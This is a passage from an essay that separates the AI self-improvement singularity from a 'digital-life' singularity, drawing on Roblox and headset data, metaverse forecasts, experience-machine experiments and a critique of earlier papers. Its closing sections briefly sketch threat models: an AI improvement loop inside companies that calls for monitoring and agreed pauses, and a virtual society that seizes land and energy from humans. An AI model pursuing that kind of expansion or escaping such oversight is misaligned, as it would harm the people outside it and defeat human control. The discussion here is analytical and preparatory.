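| Quarter | Daily users (millions) | Hours (billions) | Hours a day per daily user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 151.5 | 39.6 | 2.8 |
| Q4 2025 | 144 | 35 | 2.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 123 | 29 | 2.6 |

The figures for the end of 2025 come from GamesBeat's *Roblox stock rises 20% after earnings*, and those for the second quarter of 2026 from PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox revenue rises 36% Y/Y* (2026). The last column is the total hours divided by the number of days and users. Total hours fell mostly because Roblox lost users, since those who remained played for about as long as before.

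Roblox's daily users recovered to 138 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Takahashi, 2026, *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls*). That was 9% lower than in the same quarter of 2025, which is the fairer comparison because the third quarter includes the northern hemisphere's summer holidays. TSOH Investment Research notes that this was Roblox's first year-on-year fall in users.

The fall in Roblox's figures has explanations other than children tiring of virtual worlds. Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026) reports that two enormous hits, Grow a Garden and Steal a Brainrot, had inflated the 2025 figures. Roblox also introduced safety tools that reduced engagement, so some of the fall came from making the platform safer. By the end of September 2026, it had checked the ages of 64% of its daily users. Still, the figures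 show that a virtual world can lose users as quickly as a television channel does when a popular series ends. Castronova's comparison with colonists who sail to America and stay doesn't fit people who leave when they get bored with a hit game.

In the third quarter of 2025, two thirds of Roblox's daily users were 13 or over, and GamesBeat's *Roblox had 151M daily active users in Q3 2025* reports that this group accounted for 26.9 billion hours, or 68% of the total. Younger and older users therefore spent about the same time there each day on average. These ages date from before the age checks, when a ten-year-old could enter an earlier date of birth, so the true audience was probably younger. WN Hub's *Roblox's revenue for the second quarter increased by 36%* reports that the number of daily users over 18 rose by 32% in a year and their hours by 27%, so the average adult user spent about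 4% less time there than a year earlier.

American teenagers come closest to what the digital-life definition describes. Roblox told its shareholders that about 30% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use the platform every day. If they play for the global average of 2.6 hours a day, American teenagers, including non-users, spend an average of 47 minutes a day on Roblox. The 30% figure is the company's own estimate, and Roblox counts accounts rather than people, so it may count a teenager with two accounts twice.

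AI has made virtual worlds much cheaper to build, but there is still little data on how much people use them. Build, Roblox's tool for making a game from a written prompt, had attracted 500,000 users by October 2026, and they had published more than 70,000 games. Roblox described two of the quarter's hits as almost entirely AI-made. It did not report how many hours people spend in AI-made games, and its total number of daily users fell over the year in which these tools spread.

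### Time in headsets

Meta has spent more than any other company on making virtual environments immersive. Reality Labs, its division for headsets and smart glasses, lost $4.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, bringing its total losses close to $88 billion, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports a further loss of $4.13 billion in the third quarter, more than nine times the division's revenue of $443 million. Revenue was down 6% from a year earlier because Meta sold fewer Quest headsets.

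The losses reflect how much Meta was willing to invest, including a great deal on smart glasses, so they are weak evidence of how many people use virtual reality. Revenue is more informative because it limits how many headsets Meta can have sold. If all $443 million had come from headsets at $300 each, Meta would have sold about 1.5 million in three months. The real number must be lower at that price, because the division also sells other things. Sales are higher in Christmas quarters, but even several million headsets a year is tiny compared with the more than a billion smartphones sold annually.

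Meta has been retreating from its original plan since late 2025. That December, Bloomberg reported that executives were discussing cuts of up to 30% to the metaverse budget. In January 2026, Meta cut about 1,500 jobs at Reality Labs, roughly a tenth of the division, and closed several studios that made virtual-reality games. In February, it announced that Horizon Worlds, the social world it had launched in virtual reality in 2021, would become almost exclusively a mobile product. Horizon Worlds was meant to be where people lived the immersive lives that Zuckerberg described, but Meta decided that its best chance of finding users was on phones.

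Meta still plans to sell new virtual-reality hardware, a pair of glasses tethered to a small separate computer, for $1,299.99 in spring 2027. Zuckerberg says that Meta will release new virtual-reality devices only when it has "major breakthroughs", and no new Quest is on the way. Losses at Reality Labs, the division responsible, should also shrink. Android Central's *Reality Labs, taxes hit Meta hard in Q3 2025 earnings* gives a loss of $4.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025, slightly more than in the same quarter of 2026. Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*.

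The move into immersive environments hasn't started. Early products often fail, though, and lighter, cheaper glasses may succeed where the Quest has stalled.

### One waking day on three measures

The table shows these figures as shares of a 16-hour waking day. Meta doesn't publish the hours people spend in its headsets, so the last row is based on the deliberately generous assumption that 50 million people worldwide each spend an hour a day in virtual reality.

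| What counts | Whose time | Time a day | Share of 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything online | British adults | 4 h 30 min | 28% |
| Anything online | British people aged 18–24 | 6 h 20 min | 40% |
| Games and computers, as a main leisure activity | Americans aged 15 and over | 37 min | 4% |
| Roblox | Its daily users | 2 h 36 min | 16% |
| Roblox | All Americans aged 13–17 | 47 min | 5% |
| Roblox | Everyone in the world | 2 min | 0.2% |
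| Immersive virtual reality | Everyone in the world | 22 seconds | 0.04% |

Sixteen waking hours a day is a slight overestimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that Americans slept about nine hours a day in 2025, which leaves 15. Using 15 hours raises the British average from 28% to 30% and doesn't change any conclusion.

None of these groups reaches half, but some individuals do. For example, an office worker might spend seven hours a day at a networked computer and another two on her phone. If all time online counts, 56% of her waking life is digital, and she crossed the threshold years ago. She has never played Roblox or put on a headset, so by the other two measures her digital share is zero. Someone who believes the digital-life singularity has arrived and someone who thinks the idea is absurd could both cite her as evidence while agreeing on how she spends her day.

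Roblox clearly qualifies as a virtual environment, and on a generous reading so does a long evening in a group chat, but most of the office worker's spreadsheet work doesn't. A fair measure would therefore fall between the Roblox figures and the figures for all time online, and it would be well below half of nearly everyone's time.

### Two forecasts from 2022

In February 2022 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse, with or without a headset, for work, shopping, education, social life or entertainment. A quarter of the world's population of about 8.2 billion is roughly two billion people.

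Gartner's forecast was far too high. Roblox's 138 million daily users are about 7% of the forecast number, even if all of them stay for an hour. Other games would add to the total, but reaching the forecast would take another 14 platforms of Roblox's size, with no overlap between their users.

Gartner's forecast that a quarter of people would spend an hour a day in the metaverse can be defended only by defining "metaverse" broadly enough to include Meta's ordinary apps. 杨 reports that 3.64 billion people, or 44% of the world's population, now use at least one of these apps each day, such as Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. If enough of them stay for an hour, the forecast is met under this definition. But Meta already had about 2.8 billion daily users when Gartner made the forecast, so it may well have been true already, in which case it didn't predict any change.

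For *The Metaverse in 2040*, published with Elon University in June 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 624 technology developers, researchers, business leaders and activists whether, by 2040, the metaverse would be a fully immersive, well-functioning part of daily life for at least half a billion people. Of the respondents, 54% said it would and 46% said it would not. Pew invited people with an interest in the subject instead of drawing a random sample, so the percentages describe only this group. Half a billion people would be only 5% or 6% of the world's population in 2040, so even those who said yes were predicting far less than the digital-life definition requires.

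The written answers are more useful than the vote. Sam Adams, an AI researcher formerly at IBM, expected "a larger segment of the population" to live as digitally as possible, doing the minimum to meet their physical needs so that they had more time for virtual life. He pointed to gamers who already live this way, and expected other people to found communities that exclude the technology. Stephen Downes, of Canada's National Research Council, thought that people would find flat screens hard to enjoy once they had watched an immersive film or sporting event. So far, though, millions of people have tried a headset and gone back to their televisions and phones.

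Jamais Cascio, of the Institute for the Future, expected people to keep using fully immersive environments only occasionally, as they use games now. Headsets reproduce sight and sound very well but do much less for touch, balance, smell and taste, and he thought that long periods cut off from bodily sensation would make people ill. He expected far more people to use mixed reality, which adds digital images to the physical world. Of these forecasts, Cascio's fits the evidence best, since headset sales are falling and Meta has moved Horizon Worlds to phones.

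Mixed reality would make this question harder to answer. Avi Bar-Zeev, who worked on Microsoft's HoloLens headset and the virtual world Second Life, imagined people wearing augmented-reality glasses for up to 18 hours a day. As with Puri's smart glasses, researchers could learn little about how people live from the hours of wear alone. They would have to record what the wearers were doing, as the American time diaries already do for activities in general.

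### Whether people would plug in

Measuring the hours people spend in virtual environments can't settle the part of the digital-life definition that concerns value. The best-known test of that part is the experience machine in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a tank in which electrodes would give you any experiences you liked. Nozick added details that make it harder to refuse to plug in. You could choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out briefly to choose the next two. Inside, you would believe that everything was real. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside.

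Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug into a machine that could give us any experience we wanted, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And the machine confines us to a world that people have made, with no contact with anything deeper. If he is right, a good life depends on more than how it feels from the inside, so hedonism is false. His argument also counts against a version of the digital-life definition in which virtual life prevails simply because it is more enjoyable.

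Philosophers later asked the question of people who hadn't already chosen a side. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the scenario by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along, by mistake, and could stay or return to their real lives. Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, compared Nozick's version with a new one about a stranger who had spent half his life in the machine and half outside it. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine*, replaced the machine with a pill.

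| Experiment | Situation | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Already inside, and in real life a prisoner | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, with no information about real life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, and in real life a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Offered Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Weijers | Choosing what is best for the stranger | 55% |
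| Hindriks and Douven | Offered the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Offered a pill that gives only pleasant experiences | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Offered a pill that improves how well they function | 89% |

The two experiments that offered people the machine support Nozick's prediction, since between 71% and 84% refused it. The evidence fits his explanation less well. If contact with reality mattered as much as he thought, nearly everyone in De Brigard's experiment should have left for Monaco, but half stayed. They were also no more willing to leave for Monaco than for a real life they knew nothing about. De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has. The students may have cared more about keeping the life they knew, including their friends and plans, than about either reality or pleasure.

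The stranger in Weijers's scenario has spent equal time in the real world and the machine, so neither is his status quo. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine, and a small majority of respondents thought he should spend the rest of his life there. But people may take other people's wants less seriously than their own, so a respondent who would hate to live in an illusion might still recommend a comfortable one to a stranger.

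Hindriks and Douven's results suggest that part of the resistance to the experience machine is to its tanks and electrodes. Changing the machine into a pill almost doubled the share who accepted. But many more people wanted a pill that helped them function better in the real world than wanted the experience pill. That difference is the best evidence in the table for Nozick's view, because neither pill involves frightening equipment.

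None of these experiments can predict how many people will move into virtual environments. The share choosing the artificial life ranges from 16% to 87% depending on how the researchers described the scenario, and none of the samples was randomly selected from the public. The choice is also unlike any that people actually face. Nozick's machine takes over a person's whole life and hides this from them, whereas someone playing Roblox knows it's a game, meets real people there and can stop the same evening.

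Status quo bias may still matter for the digital-life definition. It suggests that few people would accept a sudden move into a virtual life, but people who had drifted into one over twenty years might not want to leave. Puri describes this kind of gradual shift. A child who made her first friends on Roblox would be in something like the position of De Brigard's students, and might not think of the physical world as the default. This is speculation from a hypothetical vignette, and confirming it would take decades of data on real people.

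### What people would accept to leave

Surveys about real products are a better guide to value, although they cover only small parts of digital life. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media use, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers about AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend. Its report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), found that 72% had tried one and 52% used one regularly. Among those who had used them, 31% found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends. Yet 80% spent more time with their friends than with AI companions and only 6% spent less, so time spent is a poor measure of value here too. The survey is more than a year and a half old, and AI companions have improved a great deal since, so these shares may be out of date.

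Economists can also measure value with money. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American university students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok for four weeks. The students asked for $59 on average, so by the usual standard of economics, which Castronova applied to magic swords, four weeks of TikTok was worth that much to them.

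The researchers then asked students about deactivating their own accounts together with those of other students at their university. On average, students would have paid $28 for this. They wanted to be on TikTok mainly because everybody else was, and many would have preferred a campus without it. Network effects could therefore draw people into virtual environments and also keep them there against their wishes. Answers to the first question alone would have suggested that students were glad to be on TikTok.

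## What goes wrong when the two ideas are treated as one

Because people use "singularity" for both ideas, someone who hears that it is near, or that it has failed, may look at the wrong figures. Figures on Roblox, headsets or TikTok, for example, don't show whether AI is improving AI. Yudkowsky (2007) had already complained that people were mixing three ideas about technology and intelligence into "Singularity paste". The digital-life definition is about a different subject, so mixing it in leads to worse mistakes.

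### An analogy without a mechanism

Puri compared his moment, when digital life becomes worth more than physical life, with the moment when AI becomes smarter than humans. Canales repeated the comparison for a wider audience in *Silicon Valley's metaverse will suck reality into the virtual world*. Both moments involve one thing overtaking another, but the AI crossing matters because of what the machine can do afterwards. Once AI is better than people at AI research, the pace of that research no longer depends on the number of good human researchers. Nothing similar happens when a person's online hours go from 49% to 51% of the day. A 51% stake in a company's voting shares usually gives an investor control only because company law attaches power to a majority, and no such rule applies to hours.

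Puri based his analogy on the threshold definition of the singularity, which doesn't involve a feedback loop. But readers who know the word "singularity" from Good's intelligence explosion may assume there is one, and expect the move into virtual environments to reinforce itself.

Yudkowsky compares the AI loop to nuclear fission, which accelerates if each fission triggers, on average, more than one other. The same test works for digital life. In Castronova's model, each round of moves online was smaller than the one before, even with strong network effects, so the feedback did not cause a chain reaction. Real life might differ from the model, but Puri's analogy gives no reason to think so.

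### Di Pietro and Cresci's general law

Di Pietro and Cresci (2022), in *Metaverse*, go further and treat the two ideas as cases of one general law. Most of their paper is about security and privacy, and they call it a vision paper, which gives them some licence to speculate. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The singularity is a point at which technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible and changes civilisation in unforeseeable ways. In the AI version, which they find particularly compelling, machines become self-aware or reach "continuous improvement so powerful that it will evolve beyond our control".
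2. One can restate this "almost equivalently" as "the gradual accumulation of quantitative changes" that eventually turns a thing into something of a new quality. They recognise this as a law of the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel.
3. The metaverse will bring many technologies, platforms and sensors together and generate vast amounts of data, so it is "the best candidate for a qualitative transformation".
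4. The metaverse is therefore coming because "we are at the beginning of the singularity".

The restatement in Hegel's terms loses nearly everything in the original definition, which required the change to be unforeseeable, uncontrollable and irreversible. The AI version also required a machine that can keep improving, which the recursive-improvement definition depends on. Under the restatement, boiling a kettle would count as a singularity, because the water heats gradually and turns to steam at 100°C, so a gradual change in quantity ends in a new quality. Yet anyone can predict when the kettle will boil, switch it off, and condense the steam back into water.

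Hegel's law also gives no way to work out which quantity matters or how much of it is needed. Physicists can measure the boiling point of water, but Di Pietro and Cresci name no equivalent threshold for the metaverse, whether in users, hours or terabytes.

They also reverse cause and effect. In their discussion, they say the metaverse "will likely generate" the singularity, but in their conclusion they give the singularity as the reason the metaverse is on its way. Each could in principle cause the other, but they don't describe such a loop. They seem to use "singularity" to mean a transformation of human life in the discussion and the general progress of technology in the conclusion.

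A footnote adds that von Neumann probably knew Hegel's law but avoided naming Hegel because of McCarthyism. It gives no evidence for this, and the wording of the famous sentence is Ulam's. Still, the sentence describes a gradual acceleration that ends in a break, which fits Hegel's law at least as well as it fits the idea of self-improving machines.

Their practical argument is much better. They warn that experts who study each technology separately will miss risks that appear only in combination. A metaverse platform could record people's body movements, physiological responses and perhaps brainwaves, and add them to the data social networks already hold. They want lawyers, psychologists and philosophers to study the combined technologies alongside engineers. This is sensible advice whether or not a singularity happens, because combining technologies can have large effects without one. Smartphones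 made ride-hailing possible by combining maps, location tracking and payments, which transformed the taxi trade but didn't change civilisation beyond recognition.

The paper, presented in December 2021, described the metaverse as "approaching fast". Since then, AI has improved enormously, while Meta has moved its flagship virtual world to phones. The merged definition makes it unclear whether the singularity announced in the paper has continued or stopped, whereas two separate definitions would let one say that AI has gone well and the metaverse badly.

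### Evidence for the wrong claim

Di Pietro and Cresci argued that the singularity had begun, citing powerful miniature sensors, people's willingness to share data, 5G networks, and algorithms that predict our needs surprisingly well. But an algorithm that predicts which video someone will watch next isn't evidence that AI improves AI, or that anyone wants to live among avatars.

Most of these errors can be caught by remembering that an observation supports a claim only if it would be more likely with the claim true than with it false. Rising screen time is not evidence of a self-improvement loop, because time online was rising long before AI wrote much of its developers' code, and people would probably have kept watching more video whether or not AI ever learned to do research. Weak headset sales are not evidence against a loop either, because AI companies train their models in data centres,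 and that training doesn't depend on people buying headsets.

The same mistake is possible in the other direction. Better AI could make virtual worlds cheaper and more enjoyable, but it could also improve the rest of life. In Castronova's model, the player who spends two hours a day in a free game would play for about three and a half if AI doubled the game's appeal and changed nothing else. If AI also doubled the appeal of everything else he could do with his time and money, he would still play for two hours. Predicting a migration therefore requires knowing whether AI improves virtual worlds more than the rest of life, which can't be determined from benchmark scores.

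Some evidence for the digital-life definition is weak even as evidence about digital life. Bove reports that people aged 18 to 25 were more likely to remember the last website they had visited (43%) than their partner's birthday (38%). They had probably visited the website that day, whereas a birthday comes once a year, so the comparison measures how recent a memory is and has little to do with whether people value their digital lives more.

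### Properties that don't carry over

Louis Rosenberg, the augmented-reality developer, told Canales that he was "absolutely certain" that people will one day live more in the digital world than in the physical one. Believers in an intelligence explosion can at least cite the self-improvement loop as their reason for expecting change to continue. Rosenberg's reason is that people will have no choice. He expects augmented-reality glasses to replace phones within ten years, and says that shoppers without them won't be able to see prices. This mechanism is separate from the loop and could fail for different reasons. For example, shops might keep printing price tags, or a legislature might require them to.

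People may also expect the digital-life singularity to be sudden, because the word suggests a break. British adults added ten minutes a day to their time online last year, which is about one percentage point of a 16-hour waking day. At that pace, the average share of waking time spent online would rise from roughly 49.5% to 50.5% in the year it passed half, and few people would notice. The date would also depend on what statisticians count as time online. Counting another half an hour a day would move it three years earlier.

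The move needn't make the future unpredictable, either. A share that rises by one percentage point a year is about as easy to forecast as anything in social science. Forecasters have still done badly, mostly by expecting too much. In January 2022, Bove wrote that Bill Gates expected most office meetings to take place in the metaverse within three years. When the deadline passed, people were still meeting in person and on flat screens. This was an ordinary failed forecast about a product, and it doesn't suggest that anyone has reached Vinge's limit on prediction.

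A sudden shift into virtual environments is still possible if whole groups move together, but predicting one requires evidence about how groups change their habits. The mathematics of self-improving AI can't justify that prediction.

### Definitions that cannot fail

Gorichanaz thinks the digital world already comes first for some of us, but also says that a shift of this kind has been under way since at least the invention of writing. This is reasonable as history but would be nearly useless as a definition, because an event that has been happening for thousands of years gives nobody a reason to do anything new.

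Di Pietro and Cresci have the opposite problem, because no product failure could count against their forecast of the metaverse. They write that it will be more comprehensive than anyone could describe in advance because of "its capacity of adapting and adopting any innovation". If glasses fail and chatbots succeed, then chatbots are part of the metaverse.

Proponents of each definition can avoid this confusion by saying in advance what would count as a singularity, for whom and by when. A believer in the digital-life definition could predict that by 2040 a national time-use survey will find more than half of adults spending most of their waking hours in shared virtual worlds. A believer in recursive improvement could predict that software doubling times will shrink five times in a row while compute grows at a steady rate. Either forecast could turn out wrong, and neither would be fulfilled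 just because the other was.

### The case for sharing a word

A defender of the digital-life definition can reply that words change meaning. Mathematicians used the word "singularity" before Ulam did, and Good called his idea an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky says the original meaning is Vinge's, a future that people can't foresee. If only the original meaning were legitimate, the recursive-improvement definition would be illegitimate too.

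The defender can also point out that some accounts of AI are gradual. Altman's smooth curve sounds much like Puri's twenty-year drift onto screens. An AI loop that depends on factories could take years for each doubling, and human researchers could make a single, sudden breakthrough without any loop.

Both replies are right. Nobody owns the word, and gradualness is a poor way to tell the ideas apart. They differ because one concerns the capacity to make better AI, which AI's own work increases, while the other concerns how people spend and value their time, which depends on their choices. Speakers can keep using "singularity" for either idea if they make clear which one they mean.

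### Where the two ideas meet

Kurzweil predicted both changes more than twenty years before Puri's thread. In *The Human Machine Merger* (Kurzweil, 2001), a talk he gave to computer-graphics specialists in July 2000, he promised to explain "why we will spend most of our time in virtual reality". By 2009, he said, glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, and going to a website would mean entering a virtual place. By 2030, billions of microscopic robots, or nanobots, would sit beside the nerve fibres from the senses. They would do nothing until a person wanted virtual reality, when they would block the signals from her senses and replace them with signals from the virtual world.

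Despite the title, Kurzweil says in the talk only that virtual environments will be "a place where we spend a lot of time". He treats the singularity separately, as the point when non-biological thinking overtakes biological thinking, and he measures both in calculations, not in hours people spend in virtual reality. He put a human brain at about 2 × 10^16 calculations a second (100 billion neurons, with 1,000 connections each, working at 200 calculations a second). Multiplied by six billion people, this gives his figure for the whole human race, about 10^26. He assumed biological thinking would stay at that level while computers kept improving, and expected them to overtake it in the 2020s or 2030s.

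Kurzweil has kept to this distinction. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, the nanobots will provide benefits including full-immersion virtual reality, better health and greater intelligence, and the singularity comes when the non-biological part of our intelligence predominates. The Irish Times' *Nanobots will live in our brains in the 2030s, says Google boss* quotes him expecting the same robots to provide virtual reality and to connect our brains to the cloud. Both of his forecasts depend on cheaper computing and smaller machines, so the changes could arrive together, but they might not. For example, computing kept improving quickly after 2000, yet people were still visiting websites on flat screens in 2009.

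Hutter connects the two ideas more closely. His default scenario for a singularity is a society of intelligent agents in a virtual world, running on computers that improve hyperbolically. He compares it to the online world Second Life populated by uploaded minds, which are software copies of human brains. This society meets the digital-life definition because everyone in it lives entirely in a virtual environment. But Hutter reserves "singularity" for an infinite change in some observable quantity in a finite time. He thinks an intelligence explosion would be implausible if the society's computing power stayed fixed, even if its algorithms improved. In his account, a complete move into virtual life can therefore happen without an explosion.

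Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* allows that better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. The disagreement over whether it could is about returns to research, and would be the same if nobody lived in a virtual world.

Hutter also describes how people might gradually move into virtual worlds. These worlds are easier to explore than space or the deep sea, and their makers can design them to be more interesting. Someone who adds computing power to her brain might find that the artificial part gradually does most of the thinking, until the biological part is unnecessary. She would then have moved into the virtual world one upgrade at a time, without ever deciding to leave the physical one.

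Hutter expects a virtual society to place less value on individual lives long before any singularity, because software is cheap to copy. People might take fatal risks for fun if they could restore yesterday's backup, and a government might stop paying his salary once a digital copy of him did the same research almost for free. Copies would also complicate the digital-life definition, which would need a rule about whether they count as people. Suppose 8.2 billion people spend a quarter of their waking hours online. Adding 4.1 billion uploaded copies, who spend all their time there, would raise the average to half even if no living person changed their habits.

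AI systems that generate explorable worlds are a link that already exists. Genie 4, from Google DeepMind, is a world model, an AI system that predicts how a scene should look and sound as somebody moves through it. Users can change the weather or add a character by typing a request. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported the model's launch to selected testers in October, and *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced in November that Google was opening it to eligible subscribers to its AI Ultra plan.

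Nobody could live in these worlds yet. Gangwar reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, and Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* puts the limit on continuous interaction at around a minute. Google DeepMind also lists complex interactions among several users in a shared environment as an unsolved research problem. A metaverse has to be persistent and shared, and Genie 4's worlds are neither. The same AI could still make it much cheaper to build worlds that last.

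Google DeepMind also wants AI agents and robots to practise in these worlds before they act in the physical one. It calls the ability to explore an unlimited range of realistic environments "a key stepping stone" towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things a person can. NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, the summary of a talk about the previous version, describes an "unlimited curriculum" for training agents. AI could therefore spend far more time in virtual worlds than people do. That would be irrelevant to the digital-life definition, and relevant to recursive improvement only if the agents trained there helped to build better AI. A robot that learns to use a pipette in a simulated laboratory gets better at using pipettes, much as AlphaZero got better at chess. The uses Google DeepMind describes don't include designing the next world model.

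### Four combinations

Because the links are partial, either change could happen with or without the other.

| | Most people live mainly in virtual environments | Most people don't |
|---|---|---|
| AI improvement loop | Hutter's society of minds on ever faster computers. Prepare by settling the legal status of copied minds and who controls the computers. | AI companies or robot factories improve AI at speed while people's days stay much as they are. Prepare by monitoring AI developers and agreeing how to slow them down. |
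| No loop | Castronova's exodus into worlds that people design. Prepare with privacy rules, protection for children and easy ways to leave. | AI levels off and headsets remain a niche product. Prepare for the slower effects of the AI that already exists. |

The four outcomes are not equally likely, and the two changes may well be correlated. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a loop is 50%, and that the chance of a migration is 20% with a loop and 5% without one. Both then happen in 10% of cases, a loop alone in 40%, a migration alone in 2.5% and neither in 47.5%. Four in five migrations would come with a loop, but a government that treated the singularity as one event, and prepared only for both changes together, would still be unready for most of the cases in which either happened.

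A loop without a migration leaves the least time to react, because software could improve inside a single company within months. Governments would need figures on how fast algorithms are improving, since statistics on screen time would not reveal the change in time, and they would need to agree in advance on when to pause. If the loop also ran through chips and factories, as in Forethought's "full-stack" explosion, the physical world would change dramatically while people went on living in it.

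A migration without a loop would probably take decades, so governments could adjust as it happened. They would have to consider who does the physical work and what platforms may record. Di Pietro and Cresci discuss privacy tools that other researchers have proposed for virtual worlds, such as decoy copies of a user's avatar, private versions of public spaces, and disguises, but they doubt these would be enough in a large, connected metaverse. Users might also need help to leave together, since many students in the TikTok study wanted to quit only if their classmates did too.

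If both happened, the most urgent questions would be about the people who stayed outside the virtual society. Hutter distinguishes a virtual society that turns a fixed amount of matter into better computers from one that turns more and more matter into computers. Outsiders could safely watch the first kind, although they would soon stop understanding it. The second kind would compete with them for land, energy and materials, and he expects the outsiders to lose. Protecting them would require limits on physical expansion, which rules about headsets or online privacy could not provide.
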